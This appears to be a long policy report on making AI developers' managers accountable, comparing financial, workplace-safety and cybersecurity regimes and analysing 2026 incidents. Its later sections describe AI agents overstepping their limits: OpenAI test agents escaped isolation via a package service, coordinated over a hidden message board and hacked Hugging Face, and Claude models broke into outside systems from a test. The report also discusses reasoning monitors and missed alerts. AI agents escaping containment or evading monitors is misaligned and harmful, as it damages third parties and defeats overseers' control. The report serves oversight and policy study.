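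Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) report in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that no respondents to the review wanted to change the accountability model. Mills agreed that it works while people still make the decisions, and he recommended no new senior posts. He was less confident about the two highest degrees of AI autonomy. If an AI model is opaque and its behaviour drifts, it becomes harder to identify the responsible manager and harder for that manager to show that she kept meaningful control.

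Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes Mills as saying, "Firms and individuals remain accountable for outcomes", even when parts of a model's behaviour are outside their direct control. But under the British regime a manager is liable only if she failed to take reasonable steps. If nobody knows which steps are reasonable when a model drifts, the regulator will struggle to prove a breach, and a careful manager won't know when she has done enough.

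Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on this by the end of 2026, according to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026). In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies, but no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) says the FCA's advice is that senior managers should understand the AI risks in their area, seek expert help where they need it, and make sure human oversight is more than a formality. The FCA had found that some firms deployed AI before deciding who could challenge it, and then had no clear route for raising problems.

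BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that these examples reveal little about what the regulator expects. The advice seems too general to decide a hard case. A manager who receives a monthly report on a model and has an expert to call may have taken reasonable steps, or may have watched the wrong figures. Kirk and colleagues suggest the more specific step of recording what the human overseer must do, when she can intervene and how she escalates a problem.

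The review concerns banks that use AI, and most of them buy it from others. A developer knows more about its own model than a bank does, so it is reasonable to expect more of its managers. But the difficulty also arises inside a developer. If Larkfield let an AI agent set up and check its test machines, the head of research would be approving or monitoring work she might not be able to reconstruct.

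### Other ways to make managers answer

Other laws attach personal consequences to different things, from a failure to keep informed to a false signature.

| Law | Who answers | What they must do | Personal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | Approved managers of financial firms | Take reasonable steps in their own area | Fine, suspension or ban |
| Australia's Financial Accountability Regime | Registered executives and directors of banks, insurers and pension funds | Take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures in their area | Disqualification and loss of deferred pay |
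| Australia's model work safety law | Company officers, including directors | Exercise due diligence over safety | Fine, or prison for the worst offences |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, United States | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify the company's financial reports | Up to 20 years in prison for wilful false certification |
| NIS2 Directive, European Union | Management bodies in important sectors | Approve and oversee cybersecurity measures | Liability under national law, and sometimes a temporary ban |

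Australia introduced its first accountability regime for large banks in 2018. The current regime replaced it in 2024 and has covered insurers and pension funds since 2025. Its statements and maps resemble Britain's, but the law sets no fine for a manager who merely fails to take reasonable steps. It relies more on pay. Firms must generally defer at least 40% of an executive's bonus for four years and cut it if she breaches her duties. This works quickly if the employer is willing to act, but an employer that shares the blame may be reluctant.

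Australia's work safety law is a closer parallel for physical or digital containment. Every state and territory except Victoria has adopted a version of the same model statute. Officers must keep their knowledge of safety up to date, understand the hazards of the business, and ensure the business has suitable resources and procedures. They must also make sure reports of danger reach people who respond, and verify that the precautions are in use. A prosecutor can charge an officer even if nobody has been hurt and no court has convicted the company.

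Verification is the most useful part for a company like Larkfield. A director who approved money for an isolation team would also have to find out whether the team had checked last month's tests.

Australian courts have both convicted and cleared officers under this duty. After a forklift killed a worker at Brisbane Auto Recycling in 2019, a Queensland court fined the company $3 million and gave its two directors suspended prison sentences of ten months. The business was small and had hardly any safety system. In 2024 a New South Wales court held that Miller Logistics had broken its safety duty but cleared its director because he had taken reasonable steps, so an officer is not automatically guilty when an accident happens.

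Liability can also depend on who counts as an officer. In a 2015 case over an electrocution in Canberra, a court held that the project manager of Kenoss Contractors was not an officer, because he ran a project but took no part in decisions about the whole business. Larkfield's head of research might use the same argument if she controlled the tests but not the company. Britain's method of naming posts in advance avoids this dispute. None of these cases shows whether injuries fell because officers were more careful.

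Sarbanes-Oxley makes chief executives personally certify financial reports, so they can no longer say that someone else was responsible for the accounts. They must state that they know of no material falsehood in the reports and have evaluated the controls over what the company discloses. This requirement is separate from the rule on internal controls that raised small companies' audit costs.

Prosecutors still have to prove what the manager who signed the certificate knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the certification rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A certificate about AI safety would raise the same problem, and there is also no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. A certificate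 would work better for narrow facts, such as whether an independent person checked the isolation before every test.

The European Union's NIS2 Directive is the closest precedent in technology. It covers cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, health, cloud computing and digital infrastructure, and member states had to put it into national law by October 2024. The management body must approve the company's security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and its members must take training. If other enforcement fails at a company classed as essential, authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily barred from managing it.

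NIS2 stops a board from leaving security entirely to technical staff, but it gives the duty to the management body as a whole. Unless national law or the company divides the work, each member can say that a colleague was following the details. British legislators were trying to solve this problem in banking. There is also little evidence about NIS2's results because the directive is so recent.

### Do the objections hold up?

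The evidence of defensive behaviour is fairly strong. Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and some blamed uncertainty about what managers had to document. But 93% said that people of the right seniority were still making the decisions, so managers had not generally passed awkward decisions to their superiors. More caution may also be the purpose of the law. A bank that refuses sound loans harms its customers, whereas a developer that delays a dangerous test for a day may lose little.

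Records become a problem when managers keep them instead of taking precautions. Chief executives who certify accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley often ask the managers below them to sign similar statements. This can uncover an error or merely spread the blame. The Abarca case suggests that regulators can tell the two apart, at least when they have years to investigate. An inspector could do so sooner by asking what the manager did after someone refused to sign.

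Critics also feared that talented people would avoid these jobs, but 83% of firms told the PRA that the regime had not made any senior post hard to fill. The exceptions matter for AI, because some firms struggled to find heads of operations and chief risk officers, and others had difficulty recruiting from technology companies. Demand for technical skills was high anyway, so the regime may be only partly responsible. The PRA also surveyed firms, not the people who had turned the jobs down.

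AI developers may have more trouble than banks in keeping senior staff. A banker who dislikes the British regime can leave finance or Britain, but many senior AI researchers could do the same work for a rival abroad. Lawmakers could limit this risk by naming only a few managers and by making the standard clear enough that a careful person need not fear it.

The worry about scapegoats is harder to test. After the 737 MAX crashes, American prosecutors charged only one individual, the Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Nobody had agreed beforehand which Boeing executive was responsible for the flight-control software, so investigators had to infer responsibility from the messages people had written. A statement of responsibilities reduces the risk of scapegoating by recording who is responsible before an accident, when no one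 yet knows who will want to shift the blame.

Naming a manager can also create a scapegoat in advance. Larkfield might make its head of security responsible for containment but give him no power to cancel a test. A regulator would have to check that each manager had the budget and authority to match the responsibilities, and object if not. Naming a manager should not excuse the board. Most firms in the PRA's survey thought individual managers' responsibility and the board's worked well together.

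Insurance could remove the manager's reason to be careful. British rules forbid firms to pay a regulator's fine for an employee or to insure against one. New South Wales and several other Australian states have banned insurance against work safety fines. A company or its insurer can usually still pay the manager's legal costs. A ban from the industry or a prison sentence is harder to pass on, although an employer can compensate for the risk with a higher salary. If an AI law left out a similar prohibition, developers would probably pay their managers' fines, as companies often pay damages awarded against directors.

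### A statement of responsibilities at Larkfield

No law yet requires an AI developer to write such statements. The following map shows what Larkfield's statements might contain if a legislature adopted the British design and added the Australian duty to verify.

| Manager | What she or he answers for | Limit on authority | What an inspector could ask to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Enough staff and money to carry out the safety framework | Cannot overrule a cancelled test without a recorded board vote | Safety budget requests he refused, with reasons |
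| Head of research | Safe conduct of dangerous tests | Cannot approve the isolation of her own test machines | How she checked work that she delegated |
| Head of security | An independent isolation check before each dangerous test | Cannot hand the check to staff who work for research | Tests his team cancelled, and what happened next |
| Chair of the board's risk committee | Hearing about containment from both departments, and protecting whistleblowers | Cannot rely only on the chief executive's summary | Minutes of meetings held without executives |

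The head of research's statement would need more detail. It might make her answerable for every test in which a model could write malicious software or try to leave its environment, including tests of unreleased models and tests that an AI agent runs. It would name the person who covers for her, list the decisions she may delegate and require a written handover when she leaves. It would not cover the isolation check, because she does not control it.

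If named managers had to answer personally, the head of security would have to ask for an isolation team, since he could not do his job without one, and the chief executive would have to fund it or record his reasons for refusing. If the chief executive refused and a worm escaped, he could not easily blame the head of research, though she might still be at fault if she went ahead with a test that she knew nobody had checked.

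The regulator would judge each of them on what they knew at the time. If the team had done its work well and the worm escaped through an unknown flaw in standard software, all four might avoid a penalty. The hospitals would have to claim against Larkfield itself.

A statement would be hardest to write for work that AI does because there may be no human mistake to find, as Petrin warns. Larkfield could require the head of research to set the agent's limits before each test, keep logs that a person can follow, and have someone on duty who can disconnect the machines. She could then show what steps she took even if she could not explain everything the agent did. If the agent worked too fast for anyone to intervene, the statement would have to hold her responsible for the decision to use it.

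## What has changed the internal governance of AI developers so far?

Larkfield is invented, but a similar accident happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then changed its rules on who can stop a test. Anthropic discovered accidents of its own and tightened its testing, a few months after loosening its safety policy. These events are some of the first direct evidence of what makes an AI developer reorganise, though most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

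### What the companies had promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the written safety policies of 12 AI companies as of 2025. All 12 had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such a policy. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance made up a quarter of the total score, and its criteria cover who makes decisions, who challenges them, audit, board oversight, safety culture and openness to outsiders.

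A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it, 50% if the framework gave a reasonable account with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest standard. A statement that the company "may" do something earned less than a promise that it would. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Governance score | Overall score |
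|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision on each point from the 12 frameworks would have scored 75%. This gap was the widest for any part of risk management. Most companies could have borrowed better governance from a competitor or an older industry. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and many frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

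The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing a report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. A company also earns credit for promising an outside audit, even if it picks a weak auditor. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance.

Other assessments rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI gave them almost equal scores. SaferAI's scores for Anthropic are out of date because they cover a May 2025 policy that the company has since replaced.

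### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's old policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on public reporting. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy.

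The exception for close competitors suggests that competition was the main reason. The accidents of 2026 cannot explain the change, because neither company disclosed any until July.

Expected regulation may have contributed, because SB 53's fines gave companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. But Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so the law may not have covered the pledge. A $1 million fine would also be tiny compared with the cost of a pause. Pressure from customers waiting for the next model, or from lawyers worried about a broken promise, could also have contributed, but that is speculation.

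It is unclear how much protection the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards had given. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in these filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The pledge was in force for most of that time, but such a pledge helps only if someone notices that a safeguard is off. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions, from very low to low.

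### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to exchange messages and get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

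OpenAI published a technical report in August which shows that its staff had several chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
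| 4–5 July | The package service crashed, and responders found that an intruder had taken administrator control | They repaired and rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

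The responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but eight days later the people leading the response to the next incident did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the crash as a security fault in one piece of software and fixed that fault. The agents found another way out the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. Security staff saw a compromised server, whereas alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend, might have recognised the danger in agents that coordinated without permission. The company has since said it will "clarify decision rights" for pausing work, isolating systems and approving a restart, which implies that these had not been clear enough.

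OpenAI had an internal advisory group of safety leaders, and its foundation's board had a safety and security committee. Neither could act on a warning that the people who first saw it did not pass on.

Monitoring was another gap. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning that models write as they work, in many training runs and most internal coding, but it did not use them in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so the comparison makes them look better than it should.

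Outsiders have confirmed much less about the managers than about the agents. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, but it relies on the company's own report.

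The Decoder reports that METR has called for companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible for the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks. Staff moved to security and alignment work. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

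It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning when they use tools in reinforcement learning or a test. This applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It has also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop or restart a run.

The most important change may be that engineers now need a reason to continue, rather than a reason to stop, when nobody is sure whether an alert is real. In June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

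There is some doubt about how well this worked. On 20 September another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes the state's unproven allegation that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, the company had become better at detecting escapes but was still slow to stop the run.

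OpenAI responded with a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

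### What Anthropic changed, before and after

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the effort to early April, more than three months before either company disclosed any of the summer's accidents. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old job. Most had done so by early summer.

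In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks its models learn from. Staff had been producing them faster than others could check them. During the roughly month-long freeze, reviewers found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and a repaired environment needed a new certificate before anyone could train a model on it.

This work did not prevent Anthropic's own accidents, because too little of it dealt with tests run by outside companies. In three cases, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems from a test environment where an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed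 its own failure. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic then paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. If a model tries to escape from a test, a new automated monitor blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

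Outside evaluators must now commit to a list of practices. They should verify before every test that the environment has no internet connection, and have the model try to break out under close supervision. Larkfield's head of security wanted much the same check. But the list does not require the checker to be independent, so the engineers who built an environment could still approve their own work.

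More warnings will not help much if staff dismiss them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about training environments as false, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It is now making such warnings harder to dismiss. Anthropic also admitted in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehaviour this serious.

### Which pressures mattered?

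Many of the repairs match the failures that the accidents exposed, so the accidents clearly mattered. But OpenAI's smaller incidents in May and June led to no comparable reform. By late July the agents had harmed another company and the public knew about it. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI realised that it was responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. The July incident was also far more serious than the earlier ones, so it is impossible to say how much of the response was due to the harm and how much to the publicity.

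Publicity had the clearest role in Anthropic's August changes. The company says it found its own accidents in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have kept missing them. One developer's public report therefore improved another's oversight, which is an argument for making such reports compulsory.

The April effort had a different origin. No accident was public at the time, and Anthropic says its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Much of the work protected the company's own property, such as its models and customer data. Tests that could harm outsiders received less attention. The economic theory of externalities would predict this, but one company's choices are weak evidence for the theory, and Anthropic may not have thought of the danger.

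The effect of staff pressure is harder to trace. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development, but the letter concerned the whole industry, and there is no evidence that it led to the pauses. Customers probably had less influence on OpenAI's repairs, because the agents came from internal tests and did not affect customer data or products. Business customers might still have asked awkward questions in private.

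OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because Astra, the model it was about to release, was more capable, so some of the changes might have come without the attack.

Expected regulation may also have shaped the response. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 24 August OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. The company might have changed its mind about the danger, expected tougher rules anyway and wanted to help write them, or wanted its rivals to bear the same costs. But it had begun containing its models in July, so the request looks more like a consequence of the attack than a cause of the repairs.

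OpenAI brought in outside counsel early in its response, and some of its technical experts worked for those lawyers, so it was evidently thinking about legal claims. But it also published a detailed account of the warnings it missed, which anyone suing it can now use. A company guided mainly by fear of lawsuits would probably have published less. But OpenAI may have reasoned that investigators would get the facts anyway and would treat a candid company more kindly.

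### The record under AI-specific rules

SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason is that the law counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers its narrow coverage a mistake.

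California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had to rely largely on older powers. He opened an investigation and, at the end of September, subpoenaed OpenAI for information about a wider set of incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă după scandalul AI-urilor* reports that a group of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general has also demanded answers from the company.

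On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive practices by any business, so the state could try to use it to enforce other statutes too. Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

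The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, about a third of the more than 80 it told investigators about. Most of the 80 may have been minor, and not all were successful attacks.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be up to $400,000, but the court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The rest of the claim could matter more. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, and a judge to order the company to change those practices. Such an order, like the one Florida has requested, would be close to a governance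 duty for a single company.

Europe has had less time to build a record because the European Commission could not fine developers until August, after the attack but before OpenAI's September incident.

### Could a governance duty have caught the failure?

This is analysis, since no court or regulator has decided these questions. A duty to have a risk committee would have changed little, because OpenAI already had one. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework would have helped only if the framework covered how internal tests are isolated.

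A duty to report every escape from a test environment would have had a better chance. Staff saw agents reach the internet in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. If they had been required to tell a senior safety officer responsible for the whole problem within a few days, that officer could have connected the May sightings with the June alert. The duty would have to cover harmless escapes too, because if it applied only when somebody was hurt, the first report would have arrived after the attack.

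The decision to resume testing on 7 July was another opportunity to intervene. If the law had required someone independent of the testing team to approve a restart after a serious breach, that person might have learned about the message board by asking how the agents had taken over the package service, and then refused. But a checker who made only a quick technical inspection could easily have approved the restart, because nobody knew about the flaw that the agents went on to exploit. The checker would have needed the earlier incident records and the authority to refuse while the cause was still unclear.

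Personal accountability could have supported this check. Under a system like Britain's for banks, a named manager would have been responsible for containing dangerous tests, and a regulator could have asked what she did after the June alert. The on-call staff would have known whom to tell. If they had not told her, she might still have been at fault for not setting up a way to do so.

All of these duties depend on someone recognising that the warnings mattered, which was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight because OpenAI's staff were running many tests and receiving other alerts. A rule requiring staff to stop every test after any odd signal would also delay work that helps the company find dangers before release.

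### What could a claim for damages have recovered?

Hugging Face would have a fairly strong claim that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI ran the test, its own report describes the missed warnings, and its agents had already reached the internet without permission. OpenAI could not easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and if California law applied, AB 316 would stop it from blaming the agents' autonomy. Hugging Face could argue that the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the tests closed after 5 July.

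OpenAI would answer that the agents exploited unknown flaws in another company's software. It could also point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and to passwords that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. A court might reduce the damages for these reasons.

It is harder to say what losses Hugging Face could recover. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of its code, but the company found that they had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Its main losses were probably the costs of investigating, replacing passwords and repairing systems. A court might treat these as purely financial and refuse to award damages for them in a negligence claim. The federal computer crime statute lets victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it requires intentional access, and no human at OpenAI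 seems to have intended the agents' access.

Suppose Hugging Face spent $20 million on its response and could recover all of it. If OpenAI had thought in early July that another month of testing carried a 10% chance of such an attack, its expected liability would have been $2 million. Delaying tests of its most advanced models by a month could well have cost more. The prospect of paying compensation for this accident would therefore have given OpenAI only a modest reason to stop testing, even though agents with the same abilities might have attacked a hospital or a power company.

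Under strict liability, the parties would not argue about whether OpenAI was careless, but the size of the loss would be the same. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would not have applied, because the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents would fit the case better, since the attack revealed a danger much larger than the harm it did. But Hugging Face would have to show something like reckless indifference, and OpenAI would reply that its leaders did not understand the warnings.

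Hugging Face may never sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In September Nvidia announced it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, including OpenAI, and would gain little from a legal fight with a major customer over a few million dollars.

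## Do lessons from other industries hold for frontier AI?

Direct evidence about AI developers covers a few months and mostly two companies, so lawmakers will also have to learn from banking, chemicals, aviation and workplace safety. The table compares these industries with frontier AI. Its entries are broad judgements, except for the numbers of firms.

| | Banking | Chemicals | Aviation | Workplace safety | Frontier AI |
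|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the risk | Good for ordinary losses, poor for crises | Good for established processes | Good | Good for common injuries | Poor for the worst harms |
| Pace of change | Moderate | Slow | Slow | Slow | Fast |
| Feedback from accidents | Frequent losses, rare crises | Frequent leaks, rare disasters | Rare crashes, many reported faults | Frequent injuries | Many small incidents, no catastrophe yet |
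| Number of firms | About 1,500 under Britain's PRA | More than 25,000 American sites | A few large manufacturers | Every employer | Five to ten in the United States |
| Regulator's knowledge | Detailed | Good on common hazards, less so on each plant | Detailed, but reliant on manufacturers' staff | Good on common hazards | Limited |
| Harm before a sale | Rarely relevant | Yes, at the plant | Some, in test flights | Yes, during production | Yes, in internal tests |

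Engineers know why a chemical tank explodes, so a company that fears a lawsuit knows roughly what to fix. The threat of damages gives AI developers much less guidance on the worst dangers. Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no agreed way to measure either loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. This favours a governance duty to investigate, which can apply before anyone knows the right safeguard.

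AI changes quickly, which favours liability over detailed rules. A chemical plant may run the same process for decades, but a rule about how to test an AI model could be out of date within a year. In a liability case, a court can consider what a careful developer would have done at the time, although its decision may come years later. A broad duty to manage risk can also adapt if the company keeps revising its plan.

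Workplace injuries are common enough for employers to learn from them and for victims to sue. Injuries caused by chatbots may become similarly common, which favours liability for them. AI catastrophes are more like plane crashes, because waiting for enough of them to learn from would be intolerable. Aviation partly solves this by collecting reports of smaller problems, and a duty to report AI escapes that cause no harm would do the same for AI.

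The small number of developers favours governance duties, because officials could visit each one often. It also makes liability law develop more slowly, since fewer defendants produce fewer rulings. But the regulator's limited knowledge favours liability. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* explains that American car regulators crash vehicles into walls themselves, publish the results and set national standards. No American agency has comparable control over AI testing.

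AI systems can cause harm before they are sold, which is a strong reason to favour governance duties. Factories and chemical plants can hurt people while making a product, so their safety rules cover production. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also still being tested, and product liability usually does not cover that stage.

### Seven assumptions behind broad principles

If lawmakers choose governance duties, they must still decide how specific to make them. They could adopt a principle that Larkfield, the invented developer, must keep dangerous tests secure, or a rule that an independent engineer must check the network connections before every test.

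*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles and making the requirements more specific as good practice emerges. It also recommends watching closely how developers apply the principles and urgently building up regulators' expertise. These recommendations rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How it supports broad principles | How well it holds in late 2026 |
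|---|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Safeguards can follow new risk assessments | Well |
| Many safety practices are new | Nobody yet knows exactly what to require | Well, with exceptions such as isolating tests |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | They can look for better methods | Fairly well |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | They need close oversight, though this could also support rules | Well |
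| Regulators lack expertise and information | They would struggle to write detailed rules | Well, though Europe can now demand information |
| Regulators can judge practices more easily than prescribe them | They can review what developers propose | Doubtful in the United States |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | They can afford advice and adapt | Well for the largest only |

The accidents of 2026 support most of the list. OpenAI's staff saw behaviour that did not fit their existing categories of incident, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while it faced close competition. But the accidents also showed that some practices, such as checking that a test machine is offline, can be required before the science of AI safety is mature.

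Even if developers are best at inventing safeguards, they may fail to apply them, as OpenAI failed to apply its monitors before the attack.

The most important assumption is that regulators can judge a developer's practices. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that regulators already had some of the necessary expertise, or soon would, and could ask independent experts about the rest. They also suggested requiring developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. An official who cannot find the weak point in that argument will add little by reading it, and American meat inspectors had the same trouble finding weak points in food-safety plans.

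The UK's AI Security Institute is some evidence that a government can acquire the skill. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models. Neither company credited its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's work may have gone unreported, but the contrast is discouraging.

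Schuett and colleagues accept that more specific rules might be better if any of their assumptions fails. American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules from in-house experts and moved towards principles later. An AI regulator with few experts could also begin with a handful of narrow rules that an ordinary inspector can check. These rules would miss many dangers, but Larkfield could not satisfy them with a well-written document alone.

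### Coglianese and Crum's case for leashes

Management-based regulation lies between a broad principle and a technical rule. Coglianese and Crum compare it to a leash, which lets a dog explore but needs a person to hold it. They contrast this with a guardrail, which is fixed in place and needs no attention.

They argue that AI is too varied for guardrails. One model can write software, give medical advice and control other programs, and each use can cause harm in a different way. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it targets. If a regulator bans the use of race in a hiring system, for example, the system may still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. Developers know more than officials about such problems, and their systems change faster than officials can revise rules.

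A company would instead have to describe what its system is for, look for ways it could fail, test it, and keep correcting the problems it finds. Outside auditors could review the plan. Coglianese and Crum would tighten the requirements for systems that have a bad record or could do more damage, for example by requiring the company to get the regulator's approval for its plan.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a self-driving car, still in development, that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her, and the person supervising the car was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night.

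Their argument from variety is strongest for the thousands of companies that use AI. It is weaker for frontier developers, because there are few of them and they face similar problems in containing dangerous tests. A regulator could write a common rule for containing them. But these developers' models have far too many uses for officials to list, so the argument still applies to what happens after release.

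Coglianese and Crum think leashes and guardrails can be combined. They would accept a specific rule where the right response is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks about self-harm. They also warn that without continuing oversight, companies may produce their plans as a formality. Experience in other industries supports this warning, so having enough competent overseers is crucial.

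### Too few experts in government

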